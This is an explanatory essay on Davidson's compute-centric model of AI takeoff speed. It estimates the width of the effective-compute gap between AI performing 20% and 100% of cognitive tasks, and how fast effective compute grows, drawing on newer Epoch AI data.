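# How long AI would take to go from partial to full automation as effective compute growth accelerates

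## What it means to cross from partial to full automation

The crossing from partial to full automation is the period between AI that can do a modest part of the world's cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. Its length determines how long governments, companies and safety researchers would have to notice what is happening and respond. Over twenty years, people would get long experience with powerful but limited systems, whereas a single year would barely give them time to study those systems before fully capable ones arrived.

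Forecasters usually discuss this as "takeoff speed", though writers use the term for different periods. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, looked at the earlier period between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all. The report, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), extends Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors framework. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and when developers would have that much. Davidson added an earlier milestone for weaker AI. He also combined the framework with economic models of automation, as the *Description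 of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out, so that the forecast would include the feedback from AI's own work on research.

In the basic picture, the time it takes to go from partial to full automation depends on a distance and a speed. The distance is an amount of computing power, adjusted for the quality of algorithms.

### Effective compute

Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Each operation is a FLOP, and the total for a training run is its training compute. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind Davidson's summary, estimates that the largest publicly known run in mid-2022, Google's PaLM, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

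A raw count of FLOP doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. If a developer can now train a system with half the FLOP it would have needed in 2020, each FLOP achieves as much as two did then. Davidson calls this multiplier "software", while others call it algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier. It is measured in 2020-FLOP, the number of operations needed to train the same system with 2020 algorithms. If one FLOP with 2025 software were worth ten with 2020 software, a training run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP would count as 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP.

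(This does assume that *some* quantity of compute would have been enough in 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it. An idea that makes possible something no amount of older computing could have achieved has no natural place in the accounting. Nor do training data, which the framework does not model as a separate input.)

Physical compute is in turn the money a developer spends on it, times the number of operations each dollar buys. So the effective compute in a training run has three factors:

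effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose that over some period algorithms become twice as efficient, chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and the budget for the largest run triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9.

Products are awkward to forecast with, and logarithms turn them into sums. Write E for effective compute, S for software, H for FLOP per dollar and D for dollars. Then ln E = ln S + ln H + ln D. A continuous growth rate is just the rate at which a logarithm changes over time, so

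g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

A forecaster can therefore study algorithms, chips and budgets separately and add up the results at the end.

Adding the growth rates works only if they are continuous rates, not ordinary year-on-year percentages. If each of the three factors grows by 50% over a year, effective compute multiplies by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, but adding the percentages gives 150% growth, which would multiply it by only 2.5. Davidson's rates are all continuous, which can mislead a reader who takes them for annual ones. A continuous rate of 40% multiplies a quantity by 1.49 in a year, which most people would call 49% growth.

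### Orders of magnitude a year

The distances are so large that it is easier to measure them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a 100-fold increase, and four are a 10,000-fold increase. Growth rates are then measured in OOMs a year, and the rates for the three factors add together, just as continuous growth rates do.

If a quantity multiplies by F each year, it grows by log₁₀ F OOMs a year. If it has a continuous growth rate of g a year, it grows by g/2.303 OOMs a year, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. If it doubles every T years, it grows by 0.301/T OOMs a year.

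| Growth | Factor per year | Continuous rate | OOMs a year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 28% | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 69% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Tripling every year | 3 | 110% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Half an OOM a year | 3.16 | 115% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Tenfold every year | 10 | 230% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at a continuous 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. These rates sum to 110%, or 0.48 OOMs a year, which is about a tripling. If some weaker AI needed 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP and human-level AI needed 10³⁶, covering the six OOMs between them at that pace would take between twelve and thirteen years. If each factor instead doubled every 2.5 years, as Bio Anchors roughly projected for the near term, the rates would sum to 84%, or 0.36 OOMs a year, and the same six OOMs would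 take more than sixteen years.

### Where the crossing starts and ends

Davidson defines the transition as starting when AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and ending when it can readily perform 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does, or that a person could in principle do remotely. This includes parts of manual jobs as well as office work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at a leak, listening to the pipes, settling on a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not turning the wrench.

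The automated share is the fraction of tasks that AI can readily perform at a given moment, weighted by pay in 2020. A task's weight is the time each worker spent on it multiplied by that worker's hourly pay, summed over all workers and divided by everyone's total earnings. So "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for a fifth of earnings in 2020, however many tasks that is. Tasks here are the smallest pieces of work, such as finding a relevant article rather than giving a presentation, so the question of half-performing one doesn't come up. The weights stay fixed at their 2020 values because spending on a task tends to shrink as a share of the economy once machines do it cheaply, and weights that changed with spending would make automation look smaller the further it went.

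AI can "readily" perform a task only if two conditions hold. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI can perform the task in practice, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. The milestones are about what AI could do and don't require anyone to have deployed it, so AI's actual effect on the economy could lag well behind them because of regulation or caution.

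Performing a task is different from automating it, which requires running enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the task. In a world with only enough chips to run one copy, an AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost none of them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only when the available copies can write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson's headline question is about automating tasks, but he defines the distance in effective compute by the tasks AI can perform. In the notes to the Open Philanthropy edition of the summary, he says the distinction mostly shifts his results by less than a year, because the computing power for running copies is rarely the bottleneck. The exception is a world in which human-level AI turns out to be easy to train, because it could then arrive before there are enough chips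 to run it in bulk.

Davidson calls the choice of 20% as the starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for it. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, so starting there would leave out much of the change he wanted to time. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to labour, so a fifth of the labour is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. That figure may be too high, since many of these tasks have a physical component, or too low, since AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. AI was still far from this level in 2023, when Davidson took estimates of the AI market to imply that it could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

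He could have measured economic growth instead, for example how many years it takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Statisticians already track growth, which is an advantage. But AI could become far more capable while output hardly changed, if output depended on factories and equipment that cognitive work alone can't produce.

The Open Philanthropy edition also lists problems with the task measure. The automated share will be hard to measure. The economy has no fixed list of tasks, and AI will help add new ones. The definition is vague about the cost of having AI do the work. And whether AI can do one task may depend on whether related tasks have already been automated. The measurement problem seems to me the most serious, because no official statistic gives the automated share, so any claim that the crossing has begun is partly a judgement.

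### From effective compute to the automated share

The automation gap is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform 100%. Davidson calls this the effective FLOP gap and estimates it at about four OOMs, but the evidence is loose enough that he also finds one or eight plausible. In his central scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² 2020-FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶.

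Those are two points, and a calculation of time also needs to know what happens between them. The calculations in the following sections assume a straight line: the automated share rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. With a gap of W OOMs, after x of them,

automated share = 0.2 + 0.8 × (x / W)

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. That share is 40% at 10³³, 60% at 10³⁴ and 80% at 10³⁵. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase adds only 10 points.

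The straight line is a simplifying assumption, and the true relationship could easily be curved. The automated share might rise slowly for most of the gap and then quickly near the end, because many jobs depend on the same few difficult abilities. Help from AI would then come late, and the crossing would take longer than the straight line implies. If AI instead automated the easy tasks early and the hard ones much later, it could speed up its own development over more of the gap, and the crossing would be shorter.

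Davidson's framework also rests on a more basic assumption, that one number can rank AI systems. A review of his report on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes the framework as placing every current and future AI on a single scale, with more effective compute meaning more intelligence. The review contrasts this with a view it associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects a sudden takeoff. On that view, somebody might find a new kind of AI that works far better than deep learning, and calculations about compute would then stop mattering. Davidson tentatively gives about a 6% chance to something similar, a jump somewhere around human ability worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model that connects improvements in hardware and algorithms to the automation of labour, at least lets its users change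 the requirements for full automation.

### Dividing the width by the speed

With a width and a speed, the simplest estimate of the crossing time is a division:

crossing time = width / speed

Crossing a four-OOM gap at 0.5 OOMs a year takes eight years. This is Davidson's first estimate, and it leaves out any help from AI. He compares it to a world in which companies only demonstrate the new systems and nobody puts them to work. At the same speed, a one-OOM gap would take two years and an eight-OOM gap sixteen, so any error in the gap's width changes the estimate by the same proportion.

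But the growth rate isn't constant, even in this simplified case. Davidson puts growth in effective compute at about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while developers can still claim a larger fraction of the world's chips for a single run, and at about 0.4 once they can't. The 0.5 is an average over a four-OOM gap. Dividing a two-OOM gap by 0.5 gives four years, but Davidson gets two to three, because a larger share of the smaller gap is crossed in the fast early period.

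AI's help with research has the opposite effect, making the later part of the gap faster to cross. Suppose the gap is four OOMs, with made-up speeds of 0.5 OOMs a year over the first two and 2 OOMs a year over the last two. The first half takes four years and the second takes one, for a total of five. Dividing the whole gap by the starting speed gives eight years, and dividing it by the final speed gives two. Using the average of the two speeds, 1.25 OOMs a year, gives 3.2 years, which is still too short because the slow half takes up four-fifths of the time and the average weights both speeds equally. The reliable method is to calculate the time for each small piece of the gap at the speed that applies there and add up the times, which for a smoothly changing speed means taking an integral.

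## Estimating how wide the gap is

Calculating the crossing time requires an estimate of the gap's width, which nobody can measure directly. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes the width as "very important but very uncertain", second only to the compute needed for full automation on both counts. He makes several indirect comparisons, which give quite different answers, and uses his judgement to choose a number.

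He pictures the gap with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and rising water represents progress in AI. Arithmetic lies on low ground and science on the peaks. If each task takes up an area proportional to its economic value, the gap is how far the water has to rise, in OOMs of effective compute, to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

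### An upper limit

The gap can't be wider than the distance from existing AI to AI that can do everything, as long as existing AI falls short of 20% of tasks. Davidson's median guess is that full automation requires 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP. That is ten times the Bio Anchors median for AI that transforms the economy, because he expects AI that can do every task to be harder to build. PaLM, the largest run he knew of in 2022, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The difference is 11.5 OOMs. (His summary gives 7.5 here, apparently by mistake, since the full text gives 12.)

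He then raises the lower end. He thinks even a run 300 times the size of PaLM, at about 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP, wouldn't produce AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks. That brings the maximum gap down to 9 OOMs. He also extrapolates from revenue. Every two years or so, the AI market seemed to double and the largest training runs grew about tenfold. If the AI of 2022 could do 1% of tasks, which is generous, reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings, and so a little over four OOMs. The gap would then start above 3 × 10²⁸ and span at most about 7.5 OOMs. Davidson didn't know how reliable the market figures were.

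All of this depends on the figure of 10³⁶. If full automation took only 10³⁰, the gap from the same 10²⁷ would be 3 OOMs. Davidson's best guess for the width falls to 2–3 OOMs if the requirement is 10³⁰ and rises to 5–6 if it is 10³⁸ or more. Someone who expects fairly modest training runs to produce fully capable AI can't consistently also expect a very wide gap.

### Progress within one domain

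OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much training compute, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better algorithms, so the two are roughly 300-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), apart. Based on his sense of how much better GPT-3 was, he guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, to do all of them.

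The figure of 2.5 OOMs per improvement is at least an estimate of something measurable, but the assumption that two such improvements are needed is an impression. Assuming one would make the gap 2.5 OOMs, and assuming three would make it 7.5. Davidson himself worries that people are bad at judging differences between systems much less intelligent than they are. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten tried a similar comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which he put 2 OOMs apart, and concluded only that the gap between partial and full automation is probably wider than 2 OOMs.

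Davidson also trims his figure to about 4 OOMs to allow for the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding that developers get more from a given amount of compute if they increase training data in step with model size. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would therefore take less compute than it did at the time.

In Go, an intermediate amateur and the world's best player are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of the program AlphaGo, so crossing this human range would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. If the range starts just below the level at which people can earn a living from the game, crossing it would take 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

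A reviewer of Davidson's draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, doubts that this kind of evidence bears on the gap's width at all. The evidence shows how much compute it takes for AI to go from poor to excellent at one task, but the width depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. Suppose AI always goes from useless to expert at a task within one OOM, but masters the easiest fifth of tasks by 10³¹ 2020-FLOP and the hardest only at 10³⁶. The gap is then 5 OOMs, though studying any single task would suggest 1 OOM.

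This objection seems right to me, and Davidson partly accepts it. He treats the GPT and Go results as underestimates and raises his overall figure for progress within a domain to about 5 OOMs.

### Brain size and IQ

Biology gives smaller numbers. Davidson's argument from human brains goes like this:

1. Studies of brain volume and IQ suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points.
2. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, since ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24. That gives 24 × 4.5, or roughly 110 points.
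3. Going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would take a person from being able to do less than 20% of economic tasks to being able to do practically all of them.
4. An AI model ten times as large needs about ten times as much training data, and processing each piece of data takes ten times as much compute. Training compute therefore rises 100-fold, which is 2 OOMs.

People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times the size would use only ten times as much compute over a lifetime of learning. If AI training followed that pattern, the gap would instead be 1 OOM. Using a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, halves either estimate, so the 1 OOM gap becomes 0.5 OOMs.

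Davidson calls this extrapolating "heroically". For the argument to work, the correlation has to exist because larger brains cause higher IQ, and it has to hold over a tenfold range of brain size, which is far wider than the range among healthy adults. Brain volume also has to track the brain's computing power, and extra computing power has to help an artificial network as much as it helps a brain. Finally, the two IQ scores have to match the two ends of the gap, which is a guess.

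The draft's reviewer also questions the use of the Chinchilla law here. There is some evidence that *species* with more cortical neurons take longer to develop. Cats, which have about 250 million, take two weeks to reach one early milestone in understanding that hidden objects still exist, while humans, which have about 16 billion, take eight months. But the reviewer knows of no such evidence that people with larger brains take longer to develop than people with smaller ones, and so favours halving the estimate.

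Comparisons with other animals give even rougher estimates. Human brains have about three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If that difference is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. Rat brains are about 100 times smaller than human brains, and a similar allowance for software raises the difference to perhaps 1,000 times. Davidson thinks it "not crazy" that rats could do a fifth of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, in which case the gap would be 4 to 6 OOMs. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but the estimate depends so much on the choice of animal that it is weak evidence.

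### Why AI's uneven strengths widen the gap

A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer made a similar point about the AI of 2023, which could write coherent, well-spelled essays when many people couldn't.

AI can reach the 20% mark by being good at the fifth of tasks that suit it best, even if it can't match a weak human worker at the rest. That may take comparatively little compute. To reach 100%, it must also do the tasks that suit it worst. Both ends of the gap therefore depend on AI's particular strengths and weaknesses, which the brain comparisons leave out.

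There are many reasons to expect the pattern to be uneven. Tasks differ widely in how much training data they have, how easy their answers are to check, and how well they tolerate mistakes. For example, some mistakes that are acceptable when drafting an email are unacceptable when driving a car.

Davidson's best evidence here comes from Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated how future GPT models would score on a set of benchmarks. On those extrapolations, the models would pass 90% on the first benchmark 4 to 5 OOMs before they did so on the last. Davidson lowers this to about 4 by leaving out a text-completion benchmark that closely resembles what the models do in training, and then to about 3 to account for better scaling. He then adds 2 OOMs, which is a guess, for a total of 5. He adds them because real jobs vary more than benchmarks, whose designers choose problems that are hard but not hopeless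 for current models.

Some kinds of training also take much more compute than others. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, is about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-1, with 139 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) against 117 million. But AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 only 10¹⁹, a difference of over 4 OOMs. If some valuable tasks need training like AlphaStar's, the extra compute could add to the differences in difficulty among tasks of the same kind. The draft's reviewer suggests that the easiest language task and the hardest task of the AlphaStar kind might be more than 8 OOMs apart. That somewhat overstates Davidson's gap, which starts only once AI can do the easiest fifth of tasks.

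### Long tasks and partly automated jobs

A task's "horizon length", a concept from Bio Anchors, is how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse at the task. This might take seconds of work for predicting the next word, but for running a research project it might be months before anyone knows whether the project went well. The compute needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon length.

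If ten-second horizons are enough for the first 20% of tasks and the hardest tasks need one-month horizons (about 2.6 million seconds), the gap is over 5 OOMs. With horizons of one second and one year, it would be 7.5 OOMs. The gap may be smaller, because the first 20% of tasks may need horizons longer than ten seconds, and developers may find ways to train fully capable AI on shorter horizons. Davidson calls the usefulness of horizon length "debatable" and gives the argument little weight, though he takes it more seriously if full automation needs enormous amounts of compute.

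The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a narrower gap. An AI might be able to write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan, but if preparing the plan takes as long as writing the presentation, the AI saves little time. Davidson illustrates this with a toy model of 100 basic tasks, in which each job requires 90 of them and AI is of no practical use in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it can do about 89 of the 100 before it becomes useful in a typical job, and by then full automation is close. Because "readily perform" already requires that organisations can adapt within a year, this effect would move the start of the gap closer to its end.

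Davidson doesn't quantify the effect, but picks a narrower gap than he otherwise would. The draft's reviewer is uneasy about this because slow adoption and a narrow gap may both shorten the measured crossing, but could lead to very different events along the way. The reviewer would rather model the adoption delay directly.

### How Davidson gets to four

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5. The widths below include Davidson's upward adjustments for arguments that ignore AI's uneven strengths.

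| Evidence | Width in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | over 3, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Progress within a domain | over 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | best guess 2–3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | best guess 3 | 2 |
| Horizon length | over 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | narrower | 4 |

If "over 5" counts as 5 and "2–3" as 2.5, the weighted average of the first five rows is about 4.2 OOMs. Davidson used an adjusted version of such an average as one input to his best guess of 4, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He thinks a gap below 2 would fit badly with how AI has improved with scale, and one much above 5 with the evidence from brains. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the median slightly lower, at 3 to 4. The median in his simulations is 3.3, because they exclude combinations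 of inputs that contradict what AI can already do.

The draft's reviewer has a good objection to the averaging. Several of these figures are lower bounds, which shouldn't be averaged. If one witness says a building has at least three floors and another says at least five, it has at least five, not four. On this view, the IQ argument shouldn't lower the estimate at all, and the reviewer suspects that Davidson's gap is too narrow. The reviewer still thought the crossing might be much faster than Davidson predicted, because a new algorithmic trick could make the calculation irrelevant. The difficulty of partial automation and the upper limit remain reasons for a narrower gap, however.

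In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the largest plausible gap in the detailed investigations they had seen at around 10 OOMs, from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation. They were considering whether automation might be too gradual to cause explosive economic growth, which would require some tasks to need vastly more compute than others. Their gap probably starts before AI can do 20% of tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson's 8 OOMs.

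A more basic objection is that more compute might not close the gap. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) points out that the formula for effective compute has no term for the quality of training data, and argues that 2020-era models might never gain reliable common sense by being scaled up. If so, progress could stall until somebody found the missing idea, and the gap's width in OOMs would be a poor guide to how long that took.

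### What newer models could change

Davidson made his estimates in 2023, before much larger training runs. Results from newer models could change the estimate for either end of the gap. The gap is wider than he thought if AI can automate 20% of tasks with less compute than he expected, but the hardest tasks still need as much as he assumed. It is narrower if full automation needs less compute than he assumed and his 20% estimate holds.

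The same slides put past growth in the effective compute of the largest runs at about 1 OOM a year. If that pace continued after mid-2022, the largest run would have reached around 5 × 10²⁸ 2020-FLOP by the autumn of 2026. If AI still can't readily perform 20% of tasks, Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ implies a gap of at most about 7 OOMs, which rules out the top of his range. If AI can already perform that share, the same requirement implies a gap of at least about 7 OOMs, far above his best guess of 4. But it would be just as reasonable to conclude that 10³⁶ was too high, and then the gap could still be 4 OOMs or fewer. A forecaster therefore can't tell from better models alone whether the gap is wider or narrower, and also needs to know how far the hardest tasks still are from automation.

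### What the uncertainty does to the crossing time

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time needed to cross the gap is proportional to the gap's width. Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs therefore makes the crossing time uncertain by a factor of eight, even if the growth rate is known.

| Width | At 0.26 OOMs a year | At 0.5 OOMs a year | At 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 3.8 years | 2 years | 1 year |
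| 4 OOMs | 15 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 8 OOMs | 31 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 10 OOMs | 38 years | 20 years | 10 years |

The slowest speed is the one Bio Anchors projected for after growth in spending levels off. At that speed, crossing the widest gap would take 38 years. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise thought the transition could take at most about 30 to 40 years.

(A wider gap doesn't necessarily delay full automation. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20% of tasks earlier and can start helping with research sooner.)

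Uncertainty about how fast effective compute grows multiplies the uncertainty about the gap's width. In Davidson's slides, the fast case has a gap of 1 OOM and growth of 2 OOMs a year, so crossing it takes six months. The slow case has a gap of 8 OOMs and growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing it takes 16 years. The slow case takes 32 times as long because its gap is eight times as wide and growth is a quarter as fast.

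## Estimating growth in effective compute without help from AI

The time needed to cross the gap depends as much on how fast effective compute grows as on how wide the gap is. Baseline growth is how fast effective compute would rise, in OOMs a year, if people did all the research without help from AI. Davidson's estimate of eight years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs is based on guesses he made in 2023. Newer data suggest baseline growth of about 1.2 OOMs a year, enough to cross the same gap in three and a half years. But part of that growth comes from sources that will probably run out around the end of the decade.

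### Davidson's estimate from 2023

The estimate assumes that governments, investors and large companies will at some point realize how much money advanced AI could make, which Davidson calls "wake up". When he wrote, annual investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars, but he thought that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions to world output. He therefore expected investment after wake-up to grow roughly as fast as new factories and trained staff would allow. His best guess is that this point comes when AI can automate 6% of tasks, before the crossing starts.

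The *Takeoff speeds report* splits spending on the largest training run into the amount the world spends on computer chips and the share of the world's chips that the run uses. To estimate growth in chip spending, it looks for precedents of an industry expanding under very strong demand. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, had been growing at 14% to 29% a year. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year, but munitions are much simpler to make than chips. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, so if each factory could help to set up another in that time, output would grow at 14% to 35% a year. The report averages the midpoints of three rough ranges drawn from these cases and gets 22%, which means spending on chips doubles about every three years.

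The figure for FLOP per dollar comes from the history of hardware research. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on that research grew at 5.4% a year and the FLOP per dollar of GPUs (the graphics chips on which most AI runs) grew at 28%, so FLOP per dollar doubled about 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative spending. Davidson expects annual research spending to grow at 17% after wake-up, so FLOP per dollar should eventually grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, and double every nine months.

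Growth in FLOP per dollar would take years to speed up fully, because it depends on cumulative research spending. If annual spending has long grown at 5%, the cumulative total is about twenty times the latest year's spending, so one year of higher spending hardly changes it. After spending growth rises to 17%, the total's growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles only about every three years at first, and grows by an average of roughly 40% a year over the first eight years. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that this may be too slow, since a single large jump in research budgets would shorten the lag.

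For software, Davidson expects cumulative research spending to grow at 25% a year, with each doubling of spending producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Software efficiency then grows at 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Davidson chose 1.25 to be cautious. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Dividing that rate by an estimate of growth in research spending gives about 2.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of spending. Davidson halved this figure, following Cotra, who argued that researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test and would be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for something nobody has built before. With 2.5, his forecast date for full automation would have been about three years earlier.

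| Component | Continuous rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 72% | 0.31 |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar, at first | 23% | 0.10 |
| Software | 31% | 0.13 |
| Total, at first | 148% | 0.64 |

Because FLOP per dollar speeds up, the average over the first three years is closer to 0.7. Once the chip share stops rising, the other three components give about 0.4. The *Takeoff speeds report* fairly describes all of these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Its plausible range for growth in chip spending alone is 10% to 40%.

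Davidson also gives two inconsistent figures for growth in the chip share, 3x a year and a rate of 72%. A continuous rate of 72% is only a doubling each year, while tripling would be 110%. The full text has the same problem. Davidson guesses there that the share grows by one OOM every two years and converts this to 110%, but then uses 75% in the totals. The published total of 0.7 fits the lower figure, since 110% would make it about 0.8.

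### Why a rising chip share matters most for a narrow gap

Chip output and algorithms can improve for decades, but a training run can't use more than all the chips in the world. Davidson takes 10% of the world's yearly computing capacity as a realistic ceiling for one run, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 that ceiling was 3 to 4 OOMs above the largest known run. He expected the gap to shrink to 1 to 2 OOMs by 2030, because the budget for the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's supply of computing power grew about fivefold.

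How much this helps depends on the width of the gap. Let the chip share add s OOMs a year until it has added F in total, and let everything else add b OOMs a year throughout. For a gap of W OOMs, there are two cases:

crossing time = W / (b + s), if the crossing ends before the share reaches its ceiling

crossing time = (W − F) / b, if it ends afterwards

If b is 0.4, s is 0.31 and the share can grow by one OOM, the share reaches its ceiling after 3.2 years. By then, the effective compute of the largest run has grown by about 2.3 OOMs.

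| Width | Chip share rises by 1 OOM | Chip share stays fixed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 OOMs | 2.8 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 OOMs | 17.5 years | 20 years | 2.5 years |

The eight-year figure comes from the third row, where the chip share provides one of the 4 OOMs and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. One OOM of room can save at most 2.5 years, however wide the gap. That is nearly half the time for a 2-OOM gap but only an eighth for an 8-OOM gap. The confusion between 72% and 3x doesn't affect the eight-year figure, since s doesn't appear in the second formula.

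More room would help more. With 2 OOMs of it, a 4-OOM gap would take 5.6 years. In the extreme case that the *Takeoff speeds report* describes, one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If the gap were 2 OOMs or less, that single purchase could cross it. Oddly, this is a reason to want developers to make their training runs bigger early, while AI is still weak, because they would then have less room for a sudden jump later. (Bigger runs now might also bring wake-up forward, so it isn't a simple argument for scaling up.)

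### Rebuilding the estimate with newer data

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has since published better measurements of most of the components. The first three rows below come from its *Trends in AI* (2026). The algorithmic rows measure different things, so the total can include only one of them at a time.

| Component | Growth per year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 0.70 |
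| – from spending | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| – from FLOP per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency at predicting text | 3x | 0.48 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, broader estimate | 6x (range 1x to 50x) | 0.78 (0 to 1.70) |
| Catch-up progress | 16x to 60x | 1.20 to 1.78 |

Growth in training compute is the most certain of these estimates. The trend has held since 2020, and Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs. The separate estimates for spending and hardware are consistent with this, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. The match is a little lucky, because the hardware figure covers only the period since 2023, and performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 before roughly doubling with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

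Adding the 3x estimate for algorithms (0.48 OOMs) to the 0.70 OOMs from training compute gives about 1.2 OOMs a year, nearly twice Davidson's starting speed. About two-thirds of the increase over his figure comes from algorithms and one-third from training compute. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, already put the previous decade's growth at 1 OOM a year, faster than his forecast, with 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from algorithms. So the newer data mostly show that the old trend continued, whereas he had expected growth from human effort alone to slow.

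The chip-share effect still contributes to this growth. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If compute in the largest runs grows 5x a year while the stock grows 3x, about 0.2 of the 0.7 OOMs comes from those runs taking up a larger share of the world's capacity, either by using more of the chips or by running for longer.

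The world had around 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to the same article's reference estimate. (An H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak.) Running at peak speed for a year, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Davidson's 10% ceiling is then 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which leaves room for 2 OOMs of growth over the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's run for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real training runs get less than half of a chip's peak speed, so 1.5 OOMs may be more realistic. Both figures fall within the 1 to 3 OOMs that Davidson expected if the crossing started before 2030.

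### The trouble with "largest training run"

Nobody has published training-compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models released after early 2025. The 5x-a-year figure is therefore based mostly on earlier models, and applying it to the newest systems is an extrapolation.

The extrapolation would have gone wrong in at least one case. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company focused on post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text, and did more of it on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, but outsiders can't check this because there is no public estimate.

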